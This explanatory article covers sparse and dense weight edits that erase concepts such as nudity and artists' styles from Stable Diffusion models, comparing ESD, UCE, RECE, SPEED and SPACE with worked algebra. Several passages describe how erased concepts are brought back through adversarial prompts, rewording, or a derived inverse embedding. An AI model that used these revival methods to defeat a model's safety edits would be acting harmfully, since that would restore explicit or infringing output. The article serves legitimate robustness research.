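# Sparse weight edits for removing concepts from diffusion models

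## What is concept erasure, and which weights does it change?

Concept erasure means changing a text-to-image model so that it stops generating a chosen concept but still generates others. The concept may be an artist's style, a kind of object, a cartoon character or nudity. Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models whose weights anyone can download, learned from a vast collection of captioned web images how to produce explicit material and imitate the styles of many living artists. The editor picks a target concept to remove and usually an anchor concept to replace it, such as "art" for "Van Gogh". Preserved concepts are those the edit should leave unchanged. A sparse edit tries to do this while changing few weights, leaving few of them non-zero, or acting along only a few directions of the space in which the model represents text.

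### From noise to image, by way of text

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random Gaussian noise and removing the noise in steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise and the sampler subtracts part of that estimate. Most erasure experiments use 50 steps. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a decoder network turns the final latent into pixels. The denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks its input through a series of blocks and then expands it again.

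The prompt enters through a text encoder. This separate network turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). These vectors are the text embeddings, written $c$. At each step the U-Net makes one noise estimate with the embeddings and another without them, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)]$$

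Here $x_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, and $\alpha$, often 7.5, sets how hard the prompt pulls on the image.

Inside the U-Net, text and image meet in the cross-attention layers, a design that goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Each position in the latent yields a query $q$, computed from the image features at that moment. Each token yields a key and a value, and the layer combines them:

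$$k = W_k c, \qquad v = W_v c, \qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}(q k^T)\, v$$

The product $qk^T$ measures how well a position matches each token. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the value vectors. With the prompt "a red vase on a table", positions where a vase is forming give much of their weight to "vase" and receive its value vector. Keys therefore determine where in the picture a word has its effect, and values determine what it contributes there. *ConceptSplit* (2025), a study of how to teach diffusion models new subjects, reports that changing the keys made the attention maps noisy and disrupted, so its method trains only the value matrices.

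The query matrix is a worse place for an edit because its input is the image, not the text. *FADE* (2026), which erases concepts from the video model Wan2.1, argues that text can influence that model's output only through $W_k$ and $W_v$, while changing the query matrix corrupts the output for every prompt, including neutral ones.

Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, count about 19 million parameters in the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in those of the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), roughly eighteen times as many. According to *SDXL* (2023), the newer model has a U-Net three times larger, with more attention blocks and longer text embeddings from a second encoder. Novello and Tonello suspect that edits that work on the small model often fail on the large one because information about a concept is spread across much bigger matrices. Much of the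 case for sparsity depends on this conjecture.

### Why edit weights at all?

Editing a model's weights is one of several ways to stop it from generating images of a concept. According to *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025), the others are removing the material from the training data, which requires very expensive retraining, and filtering prompts or outputs, which deployed services commonly do despite false alarms and misses. A filter may well be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

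The first Stable Diffusion release came with public weights and a filter that blanked out images it classified as unsafe, but anyone who ran the code could switch the filter off. Methods that steer the image away from a concept during generation have the same weakness. Retraining on filtered data does not, but it takes a lot of compute and may have limited effect. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained on data filtered for explicit images, took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts, a standard test set), a nudity detector still flagged 417 of its images, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

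An edit to the weights is stored in the model file itself, so anyone who copies the file also gets the edit, and there is no separate module to remove. Gandikota and colleagues also claimed that users could not circumvent their edit even with access to the weights, but later audits showed that altered text inputs and light retraining could get around it.

### Named styles, unnamed nudity

The same 2023 paper introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which is no longer a recent method but still the clearest demonstration that the choice of weights matters. ESD trains an edited copy of the model against a frozen original. When the prompt names the target, the copy must learn to output

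$$\epsilon(x_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)]$$

with both estimates taken from the original. This is the guidance formula above with its sign reversed, so the name of the concept now pushes the image away from the concept, with strength $\eta$. The training needs no images beyond those the model makes itself.

Gandikota and colleagues applied this training to different parts of the U-Net. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the other layers. After they erased "Van Gogh" with ESD-x, the style disappeared when the prompt named him, and other painters' styles barely changed. ESD-u also removed traces of Van Gogh from many other artists' styles. Their explanation is that cross-attention contributes to a car's appearance when the prompt contains the word "car", while self-attention, which combines information from different positions in the image,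 does so with or without the word.

The narrow effect is desirable when removing an artist's style. Thirteen participants rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that an image was by the same artist as five real works. Imitations by the unedited model averaged 3.21. The average fell to 1.12 after ESD-x removed that artist and to 2.92 after it removed a different one, so the edit slightly weakened other artists' styles too.

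Nudity is harder to remove because it can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the sexual category of I2P, a combined classifier assigned the unedited model's images an average probability of unsafe content of 0.35. ESD-x reduced this to 0.23 and ESD-u to 0.12, both at strength $\eta = 3$. But ESD-u, the broader edit, also weakens other concepts. Across ten ESD-u models, each with one object class removed, a classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the removed class and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the other nine. Raising the strength of the nudity edit from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

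A cross-attention edit can suppress a concept even when the prompt uses different words from the ones erased. In a smaller test, Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase paraphrases such as "Parisian Iron Lady" and then prompted the model for the Eiffel Tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images before the edits and in 38 on average after them. Presumably the text encoder places the paraphrase and the name close together, so an edit to one partly affects the other.

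Many later methods still edited the cross-attention layers. Of the six methods that Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, all but ESD-u change only cross-attention projections. One of these, UCE, computes new key and value matrices by formula instead of training. Most sparse edits therefore start from the layers best suited to removing a named style, and their ability to remove nudity is the most in doubt.

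### Three criteria and six measures

Novello and Tonello judge an edit by its efficacy (the target is gone), its specificity (other concepts survive) and its robustness (prompts designed to bring the target back fail). *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses the same criteria but calls them effectiveness, preservation and robustness. A survey, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), divides specificity into overall image quality and "locality", which means that closely related concepts are undamaged. This distinction is useful because an edit meant to remove one Impressionist's style can leave unrelated images intact but damage the styles of other Impressionists. *MACE* (2024) also tests whether synonyms of the target are erased.

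Most of the measures rely on one of two pretrained networks. CLIP maps images and text into a shared space, where an image and a matching caption lie close together. Inception is an image classifier whose internal features are used to compare sets of images.

| Measure | What it compares | Target concept | Preserved concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | An image with a text, by cosine similarity | Lower is better | Higher is better |
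| CLIP accuracy | Whether an image lies closer to the concept's name than to the anchor's | Lower is better | Higher is better |
| KID (Kernel Inception Distance) | Images from the edited model with images from the original | Higher means more change | Lower is better |
| FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) | Generated images with real photographs | Seldom used | Lower is better |
| Nudity count | Images, or body parts, that a detector flags | Lower is better | Not applicable |
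| Attack success rate | Share of attacks after which the concept appears | Lower is better | Not applicable |

CLIP scores vary within a narrow range. Papers often multiply them by 100, and on that scale unedited SDXL scores 33.81 for Van Gogh. The score is a crude measure of general quality. In the ESD experiments, which used the original scale, the unedited model scored 0.1592 on everyday captions and the harshest steering method scored 0.1583, while real photographs scored lower than both, at 0.1561. For a target concept, a low score can mean that the model drew a good image of something else or that the image was incoherent.

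*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) defines CLIP accuracy as a two-way choice between target and anchor, so an image that shows neither still counts as one or the other. An image full of Van Gogh's brushwork may also be closer to "art" than to his name. KID is also ambiguous for the target concept. Novello and Tonello describe a larger value there as a more destructive erasure, which is not necessarily a better one. KID is easier to interpret for preserved concepts, since any large distance from the original model's output is suspect.

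FID summarises each set of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its Inception features:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_r \Sigma_g}\right)$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. A typical test, as in *ActErase* (2026), uses 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. An edited model can beat its original on this test: ESD-u scored 13.68 against 14.50, perhaps because COCO contains no nudity. Fuchi and Takagi object that Inception learned its features from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and is a poor judge of prompts unlike COCO's. They prefer CMMD, a distance built on CLIP features. Nor do FID values carry over well from one paper to another. For one setting of a rival method, Gandikota and colleagues measured 18.71 where its own paper had reported 16.90.

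CLIP score and FID can both miss the harm that erasure does to a model's other images. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), which introduced UCE, reports a test that erased growing numbers of artists from one model. After 50 artists were erased, the two measures had barely changed on COCO captions, with CLIP score going from 31.32 to 31.22 and FID from 14.49 to 15.10. But LPIPS, which measures the perceptual distance between the images that the original and edited models make from the same prompt and starting noise, had risen to 0.22, from 0.05 after a single erasure. CLIP score and FID did not worsen sharply until 500 artists were erased, when they reached 21.06 and 72.40. LPIPS can overstate the harm, though, because a different image may be just as good.

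Nudity counts depend on the detector's cut-off and the prompts used. The usual detector, NudeNet, gives each exposed body part a confidence score, and the experimenter chooses the cut-off. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) both set it at 0.45, while Novello and Tonello set it at 0.6, which flags fewer images. Tests that share the name I2P can also use different prompts. Gandikota and colleagues ran all 4,703 I2P prompts, and version 1.4 of the unedited model produced nudity on about 17% of them. Novello and Tonello ran only the 142 prompts related to nudity, and version 1.5 produced it on 66.9%.

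The detector also makes mistakes. The ESD paper notes a high rate of false positives for male genitalia, and *Localized Concept Erasure* adds safety ratings from a vision-language model because it found the classifier less reliable on its own. I2P is an implicit test because its prompts can lead to nudity without asking for it. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports results for explicit prompts such as "naked figure" separately, which is sensible because ESD-x and ESD-u behave so differently on prompts that don't name the concept.

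Attack success rate (ASR) should measure how often an erased concept returns when someone tries to bring it back. *ActErase* and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), however, use ASR for a comparison of outputs before and after the edit, with no attacker involved. Novello and Tonello simply report how often nudity appears in response to two sets of hostile prompts. Ring-A-Bell supplies 285 prompts. MMA-Diffusion supplies 1,000 explicit prompts, 1,000 adversarial ones, and 1,000 adversarial ones with non-dictionary words removed. The adversarial prompts in both sets are suited to Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a low rate on another model could simply mean that the attack works poorly on that model. Detectors can also overstate how often a concept returns. Shi and colleagues found that detectors counted "cat" as revived in images that contained cat fur but no cat.

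Simply rewording a prompt can also bring back an erased concept. Fuchi and Takagi used the prompt "A painting of starry night" on a model from which an adapter-based method had erased Van Gogh's style, and the style returned. Across 11 methods and 18 concepts, they found many edited models vulnerable to such rewording, even where the edit had preserved unrelated concepts well. A low count of images showing the concept on a fixed list of prompts is therefore evidence only about those prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude more generally that a concept's absence from the images does not establish that it has been removed from the model.

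## What does a dense edit do, and in what senses can an edit be sparse?

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is a good example of a dense edit, and SPACE, which sets most cross-attention weights to zero, starts from the same loss. UCE needs only text embeddings, not generated images, and computes new key and value matrices for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in about a second. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) groups it with other least-squares methods, including its predecessor TIME. TIME changed a model's defaults, such as red roses, by mapping "a pack of roses" to "a pack of blue roses". UCE maps a target to an anchor in the same way. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections.

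### The loss and its solution

Let $W^{\circ}$ be an original key or value matrix and $W$ the edited one. $E$ is the set of target embeddings $c$, each with an anchor $c^*$, and $P$ is the set of preserved embeddings $p$. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the UCE loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(W)=\sum_{c\in E}\|Wc-W^{\circ}c^*\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_{p\in P}\|Wp-W^{\circ}p\|^2+\lambda_2\|W-W^{\circ}\|_F^2$$

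The first term is small when the target produces the output that the anchor used to produce. The second is small when preserved concepts keep their old outputs. The third is the sum of the squared changes to every weight, so it keeps $W$ close to $W^{\circ}$. Gong and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.1, while Novello and Tonello set both to 1 for SPACE.

Every term is quadratic in $W$, so the loss has a single minimum, at the point where its derivative is zero:

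$$\sum_{c\in E}(Wc-W^{\circ}c^*)c^T+\lambda_1\sum_{p\in P}(W-W^{\circ})pp^T+\lambda_2(W-W^{\circ})=0$$

Collecting the terms in $W$ gives the closed-form solution:

$$W=W^{\circ}\Big(\sum_{c\in E}c^*c^T+\lambda_1\sum_{p\in P}pp^T+\lambda_2I\Big)M^{-1}$$

$$M=\sum_{c\in E}cc^T+\lambda_1\sum_{p\in P}pp^T+\lambda_2I$$

The closeness term also ensures that $M$ has an inverse. $M$ has as many rows as the text embedding has dimensions, and each embedding on the lists raises its rank by at most one, so short lists alone cannot make $M$ invertible. Gandikota and colleagues use only the first two terms in their main text and make $M$ invertible by adding every coordinate direction of the embedding space to the preserved list. Their appendix shows that this is equivalent to adding TIME's closeness term.

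The list of preserved concepts matters more for some targets than for others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to avoid disturbing the styles of artists on neither list. When they erased object classes, they preserved nothing explicitly. Before the edit, a classifier's average accuracy was 78.2% on both the erased class and the other classes. Afterwards, it was 2.6% on the erased class and 79.8% on the others. Artists' names presumably have more similar embeddings than "church" and "French horn" do. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) describes the reliance on an explicit list as one drawback of closed-form edits. Its method leaves the weights unchanged and removes a direction from the value vectors during generation.

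### An example with two weights

Suppose a layer has one output and each embedding has two numbers. The original weights are $W^{\circ}=(1,\,0.2)$. The target $(1,0)$ therefore produces 1, and the anchor $(0,1)$ produces 0.2. With $\lambda_2=1$ and nothing preserved, the loss is

$$(w_1-0.2)^2+(w_1-1)^2+(w_2-0.2)^2$$

The first two terms pull $w_1$ equally towards 0.2 and 1, so it settles at 0.6. Nothing moves $w_2$ from 0.2. The edited weights are $W=(0.6,\,0.2)$, and the target's output is now halfway to the anchor's.

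The output stops halfway because the closeness weight $\lambda_2$ happens to equal the target's squared length, $\|c\|^2$. With one target and nothing preserved, the output moves a fraction $\|c\|^2/(\|c\|^2+\lambda_2)$ of the distance. Lowering $\lambda_2$ to 0.1 would bring the output down to about 0.27.

A third concept, with the embedding $(1,1)$, overlaps with the target, so the edit also lowers its output, from 1.2 to 0.8. Adding this concept to the preserved list with $\lambda_1=1$ gives $W=(0.68,\,0.36)$, which brings its output back up to 1.04 but also raises the target's output from 0.6 to 0.68. The second weight has now changed too. The first edit changed only one weight because the target's embedding lay exactly along a coordinate axis, which real text embeddings do not.

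### A dense change of low rank

Subtracting $W^{\circ}$ from the solution isolates the change:

$$W=W^{\circ}+W^{\circ}\sum_{c\in E}(c^*-c)\,c^TM^{-1}$$

Gandikota and colleagues derive a similar expression in an appendix, and *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same form for an edit with no preserved concepts. The conclusion about rank that follows is derived from the formula, not quoted from either paper.

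Each term of the sum is a column, $W^{\circ}(c^*-c)$, multiplied by a row, $c^TM^{-1}$, so its rank is at most one. The rank of the whole change therefore cannot exceed the number of erased embeddings. Preserved concepts change $M$, and therefore the direction of each row, but they don't raise this limit.

For a single erased embedding, the effect on any other text embedding $x$ is

$$Wx-W^{\circ}x=W^{\circ}(c^*-c)\cdot(c^TM^{-1}x)$$

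The last bracket is a single number that measures how far $x$ lies along one direction. The edit adds the same vector, scaled by that number, to every output. The column and the row seldom contain zeros, so the edit changes nearly every weight. UCE's edit is dense in this sense, although the change depends on very few directions of the text embedding.

### Sparse change, sparse weights and low-rank change

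"Sparse" can describe the change to the weights, the edited weights themselves or, loosely, the directions on which the edit acts. An SDXL matrix with 1,280 rows and 2,048 columns, for example, has 2,621,440 entries.

A *sparse change* leaves most entries at their original values. If a mask limits the edit to 1% of this matrix, at most 26,214 entries change, and the edited matrix still contains almost no zeros.

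*Sparse weights* means that most entries of the edited matrix are zero. At 85% sparsity, 393,216 entries remain non-zero. If the original matrix had no zeros, the edit must have changed at least 2,228,224 entries, so a dense change can produce sparse weights.

A *low-rank change* acts on only a few directions of the text embedding. A rank-one change is the product of a column of 1,280 numbers and a row of 2,048, so 3,328 numbers are enough to specify it, but it can alter all 2.62 million entries of the matrix. UCE makes a rank-one change when it erases one embedding. Erasing 100 embeddings could take up to 332,800 numbers, about 13% of the number of entries in the matrix.

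| Edit to the 1,280 × 2,048 matrix | Entries that differ from the original | Non-zero entries afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse change, 1% mask | At most 26,214 | About 2.62 million |
| Sparse weights, 85% zeros | At least 2.23 million | 393,216 |
| Low-rank change, rank one | Up to 2.62 million | About 2.62 million |

An edit that is sparse in one sense need not be sparse in the others. Applying a random 1% mask to a rank-one change leaves few altered entries but usually gives the change a much higher rank. A matrix with 85% of its entries zero can still have full rank if the zeros are scattered, and it then responds to as many independent directions of the text as before.

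Papers often blur these distinctions. Novello and Tonello write that their penalty encourages larger changes to fewer parameters "while zeroing out the rest". But setting a weight to zero also changes it, and their penalty applies to $W$ itself, not to the difference from $W^{\circ}$, so it produces sparse weights. They also describe confining a concept to a "lower-dimensional subspace", meaning a smaller set of influential weights. A rank-one edit is confined to a subspace in a different sense, because it responds to one direction of the text embedding.

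Gong and colleagues use another measure when they report that UCE modifies 2.23% of the U-Net. This is the share of the network's weights in the key and value matrices, and the edit is dense within those matrices.

### RECE: erasing what still evokes the concept

After UCE maps "nudity" to the empty prompt, the word yields landscapes and other unrelated images. Gong and colleagues showed that a different embedding could make the edited model produce nudity again. Their method, RECE (Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure), finds such an embedding $c'$ and erases it too.

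RECE begins with an ordinary UCE edit. It then looks for the embedding whose keys and values in the edited model are closest to those that the target $c$ had in the original:

$$\min_{c'}\sum_i\|W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\|^2+\lambda\|c'\|^2$$

The sum runs over all the key and value matrices, and the minimum again has a closed form. RECE feeds $c'$ back into the UCE formula as a new target, then repeats the search on the newly edited model. The penalty on the length of $c'$ limits damage to unrelated concepts, since erasing an embedding of zero would change nothing. Without the penalty, Gong and colleagues found that images of unrelated concepts got markedly worse. They used three rounds to erase nudity and one to erase an artist's style. In further rounds on nudity, the search found embeddings that no longer produced nude images, and erasing those would only have damaged the model.

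UCE's formula explains why $c'$ exists. All the cross-attention layers read the same text embeddings, so UCE multiplies every key and value matrix on the right by the same matrix, $A$. Except in special cases, $A$ has an inverse, and the embedding $A^{-1}c$ then restores exactly the keys and values that the target had before the edit. In the two-weight example this embedding is $(2,-1)$, because $0.6\times2-0.2=1$. This follows from the algebra, though Gong and colleagues don't claim it. Anyone who has the weights can supply the embedding directly, but someone who can only type prompts may not be able to undo the edit, because there may be no prompt that the text encoder turns into $A^{-1}c$.

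In practice, RECE still removed much more nudity than UCE. On the full I2P set, NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts in images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The FID between the edited and original models' images for COCO captions was 1.82 with UCE and 2.82 with RECE, a fairly small increase. The whole RECE edit took 3.4 seconds. The Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded 13.4% of the time against RECE and 33.1% against UCE. UnlearnDiff, an attack that uses access to the model's weights, still succeeded 65.5% of the time against RECE, compared with 79.6% against UCE.

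RECE removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity, reducing the count of female body parts from 204 to 8 and of male ones from 56 to 10. Gong and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the target. In 60 images the unedited model generated from the prompt "nudity", the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. An embedding derived from that word inherits the bias, and an edit confined to a few directions can easily miss parts of the concept that the word rarely produces.

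### SPEED: keeping the change away from preserved concepts

SPEED (Li et al.) protects preserved concepts with a constraint instead of UCE's penalty. It collects their embeddings in a matrix $C_0$, finds the directions orthogonal to all of them (the null space), and projects the weight change $\Delta W$ onto those directions. This makes $\Delta W\,C_0=0$, so the preserved concepts keep exactly the keys and values they had.

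In the two-weight example, preserving the output for $(1,1)$ exactly requires the change to be a multiple of $(1,-1)$. A penalty of 1 on the size of the change gives roughly $W=(0.73,\,0.47)$. The preserved output stays at 1.2, whereas it fell to 1.04 under UCE. The target's output is 0.73, compared with 0.68 under UCE, but a weaker penalty would lower it without changing the preserved output.

Li and colleagues criticise UCE because its loss implies a preservation error with a lower bound above zero, but this isn't true of every set of concepts. If the target and preserved embeddings are linearly independent, some weight change satisfies UCE's first two terms exactly. But UCE needs an invertible $M$, so in practice it must either include the closeness term or list so many embeddings that usually no single change fits them all exactly. Either choice normally leaves some error.

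SPEED's constraint becomes harder to meet as the list grows. The null space has as many dimensions as the embedding, minus the number of independent preserved directions. In SDXL, 2,048 independent embeddings would leave no room for any edit. If too little room remains, SPEED has to include directions that preserved concepts use slightly, and the guarantee becomes approximate. Li and colleagues therefore choose the list carefully:

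- They drop concepts that an unconstrained edit would barely affect.
- They add variants of the remaining ones, perturbed along directions to which $W$ responds least.
- They hold fixed the embeddings of the start-of-text token and the empty prompt, because every image depends on them.

These refinements account for the improvement over UCE in Li and colleagues' test on Van Gogh. The basic null-space edit gave an average FID of 50.43 between images in four other painters' styles before and after the edit. The figures they report for UCE average 44.46, so the exact constraint alone did worse than UCE's penalty. Adding all three refinements lowered the null-space edit's average to 29.35.

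SPEED's advantage over UCE is much larger when there are many targets. Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how often a face classifier recognised another 100 whom they wanted to keep. The unedited model scored 89.7%, SPEED 85.5% and UCE 20.9%. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 26.53 to 26.22 with SPEED and to 13.49 with UCE. SPEED took five seconds. It left 5.9% of the erased celebrities' images recognisable, whereas UCE left none.

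That collapse is hard to reconcile with the artist test in the UCE paper, where erasing 100 artists lowered the CLIP score by only 1.24 points. Gandikota and colleagues preserved the other 900 of their 1,000 artists, which may explain part of the difference. Faces may also be harder to separate from one another than painting styles.

RECE and SPEED both make dense, low-rank changes. RECE adds a few more directions with each round, and SPEED's projection cannot raise the rank above the number of erased embeddings.

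### Do dense edits fail on SDXL because its matrices are large?

Novello and Tonello report that closed-form edits lose much of their effect on SDXL, particularly for artistic styles and nudity, and attribute this to the size and redundancy of its key and value matrices. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, report that these matrices make up 2.23% of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL, so they grew much faster than the rest of the network. Novello and Tonello add that many matrices would satisfy UCE's erasure and preservation terms, and that the closeness term selects the one with the smallest total change, which tends to "diffuse tiny updates across the entire matrix".

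The explanation that redundancy "may compromise" erasure is a hypothesis, as the word "may" indicates. SDXL differs from version 1.5 in more than the size of its matrices, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate that cause.

The loss of effect also varies by method. On I2P prompts, UCE reduced the rate of nude images from 66.9% to 39.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the number of nude images from 61 to 37 on SDXL, relative reductions of 41% and 39%. RECE's relative reduction fell from 74% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62% on SDXL, and SPEED's fell from 28% to 16%. For Van Gogh's style, SPEED lowered the CLIP score from 28.75 to 26.29 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in its own paper, but only from 33.81 to 33.49 on SDXL in Novello and Tonello's tests. UCE barely lowered it on either model.

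UCE's formula also gives little reason to think that small weight changes have a weak effect, because the output for the target sums over 2,048 entries, each of which may change only slightly. For one target with nothing preserved, the fraction of the distance that the target's output moves toward the anchor's depends on the embedding's length and $\lambda_2$, not on the number of weights in the matrix. If the target's output has already reached the anchor's, increasing the erasure strength can achieve little. This is consistent with Novello and Tonello's finding that increasing UCE's erasure strength on SDXL did not help.

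RECE's results on SDXL are the best evidence that density alone doesn't explain weak erasure. RECE edits the same large matrices densely, but when Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh and Monet together, it lowered Van Gogh's CLIP score to 30.23, close to SPACE's 30.09, while UCE left it at 33.55. When they erased nudity, 23 images still contained it with RECE and 16 with SPACE.

UCE's weakness, on either model, more likely comes from erasing too few embeddings. It edits the embedding of a concept's last token, but other tokens in the prompt may also carry the concept, and a paraphrase may produce a different embedding. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* similarly argues that closed-form methods define the target by a few short prompts that name it, and that paraphrases consistently bypass the edit. If so, covering more directions of the text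 embedding would improve UCE, whether or not the edited matrices contained any zeros.

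## How does an edit that sets most cross-attention weights to zero erase a concept?

SPACE (SParse cross-Attention-based Concept Erasure) keeps UCE's loss, with its targets, anchors and preserved concepts, and adds a penalty on the size of every weight. On SDXL, the penalty sets 80% to 90% of the key and value weights to zero. Novello and Tonello published the method as a preprint in May 2026. In their tests on SDXL, it suppresses nudity and Van Gogh's style much more strongly than UCE does. It is less clear how much of this comes from targeting the concept and how much from weakening the text's influence on the image in general.

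### Why the penalty produces exact zeros

Novello and Tonello begin with a constrained problem: minimise the UCE loss $\mathcal{L}(W)$ while leaving at most $R$ entries of $W$ non-zero. Trying every possible set of $R$ entries is hopeless in a matrix with 2.6 million of them. They therefore replace the limit with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which is the usual substitute:

$$\mathcal{J}(W)=\mathcal{L}(W)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|$$

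A larger $\lambda$ gives more zeros. It is separate from $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which still set the strength of preservation and of closeness to the original weights.

A penalty on squared weights shrinks them but hardly ever makes them zero, because its slope fades as a weight approaches zero. The penalty $\lambda|w|$ has a slope of size $\lambda$ however small the weight is, so a weight stays at zero unless the rest of the loss falls faster than $\lambda$ as the weight moves away. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) expresses this through the corner of $|w|$ at zero, where any number between −1 and 1 counts as a slope. Zero is the minimum whenever one of these slopes, multiplied by $\lambda$, cancels the slope of the rest of the loss.

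For a single weight whose other terms add up to $\tfrac{1}{2}cw^2-vw$, *Machine Learning Optimization Algorithms & Portfolio Allocation* (2019) derives the solution, known as soft thresholding:

$$w=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |v|\le\lambda\\[2pt] \dfrac{v-\lambda\,\text{sign}(v)}{c} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the pull of the other terms on a weight at zero, and $c$ is their curvature. The weight stays at exactly zero if the pull is weak; otherwise it is non-zero, but smaller than it would be without the penalty.

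### The two-weight example with a penalty

In the earlier example the original weights were $(1,\,0.2)$, the target was $(1,0)$ and the anchor was $(0,1)$. With $\lambda=0.5$ the loss becomes

$$(w_1-0.2)^2+(w_1-1)^2+(w_2-0.2)^2+0.5\,(|w_1|+|w_2|)$$

For $w_1$, the curvature is 4 and the pull is 2.4, so the weight is $(2.4-0.5)/4=0.475$. For $w_2$, the pull is 0.4, which is less than $\lambda=0.5$, so the weight becomes zero. A squared penalty, $0.5\,w_2^2$, would have made it 0.133.

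The table compares this result with those of UCE and two variants. The last column shows the output for $(1,1)$, a concept that overlaps with both the target and the anchor and which none of these edits is designed to preserve.

| Edit | $W$ | Target | Anchor | Overlapping concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| UCE | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.5$ | (0.475, 0) | 0.475 | 0 | 0.475 |
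| SPACE with no concepts given | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Same penalty on the change | (0.725, 0.2) | 0.725 | 0.2 | 0.925 |

SPACE lowers the target's output further than UCE does, but it also eliminates the anchor's output. If the anchor is "art", for example, that word no longer has the effect that was supposed to replace the target's. The overlapping concept loses more than half of its output.

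The penalty pulls the target's output towards zero, which brings it closer to the anchor's output only if the anchor's is smaller. If the anchor's original output had been 1.8, UCE would have raised the target's output from 1 to 1.4, but the penalty would have limited it to 1.275, further from the anchor's.

Preserving concepts makes it harder to set weights to zero. Adding $(1,1)$ to the preserved list with $\lambda_1=1$ changes SPACE's solution to $(0.63,\,0.26)$, which has no zeros because the preserved concept depends on the second weight. The preserved concept's output is then 0.89, compared with 1.04 under UCE and 1.2 before editing.

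In the last row of the table, penalising $|W-W^{\circ}|$ instead of $|W|$ produces a sparse change, in which only the first weight changes and the second keeps its original value. SPACE penalises $W$ itself, so it changes the weights it sets to zero and, in general, the weights that remain nonzero too.

### The loop that finds the solution

In a real matrix, the loss depends on the combined response of a row's weights to each embedding, so the best value for one weight depends on the others. Soft thresholding can't solve for all of them at once, so SPACE approaches the solution in steps, using an algorithm called FISTA. *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009) introduced FISTA as a faster version of ISTA, an older method that is equally simple.

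Each iteration takes a step down the slope of the UCE loss and then shrinks every weight:

$$W^{(k)}=\mathcal{T}_{\lambda\gamma}\big(\theta^{(k)}-\gamma\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(k)})\big),\qquad \mathcal{T}_{\alpha}(x)=\max(|x|-\alpha,\,0)\,\text{sign}(x)$$

The shrinkage operator $\mathcal{T}_{\alpha}$ subtracts $\alpha$ from entries above $\alpha$, adds $\alpha$ to entries below $-\alpha$, and sets the rest to zero (*A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, 2026). The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is twice the sum that equals zero at UCE's solution, so computing it requires only the text embeddings and the original matrix.

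The step size is $\gamma=1/L$, where

$$L=2\Big(\sigma_{\max}\Big(\sum_{c\in E} cc^T\Big)+\lambda_1\,\sigma_{\max}\Big(\sum_{p\in P} pp^T\Big)+\lambda_2\Big)$$

and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of a matrix. $L$ is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves in any direction, and steps of this size guarantee convergence.

The point $\theta$ supplies the momentum. Instead of starting each step from the latest weights, the algorithm continues a little way in the direction of the last move:

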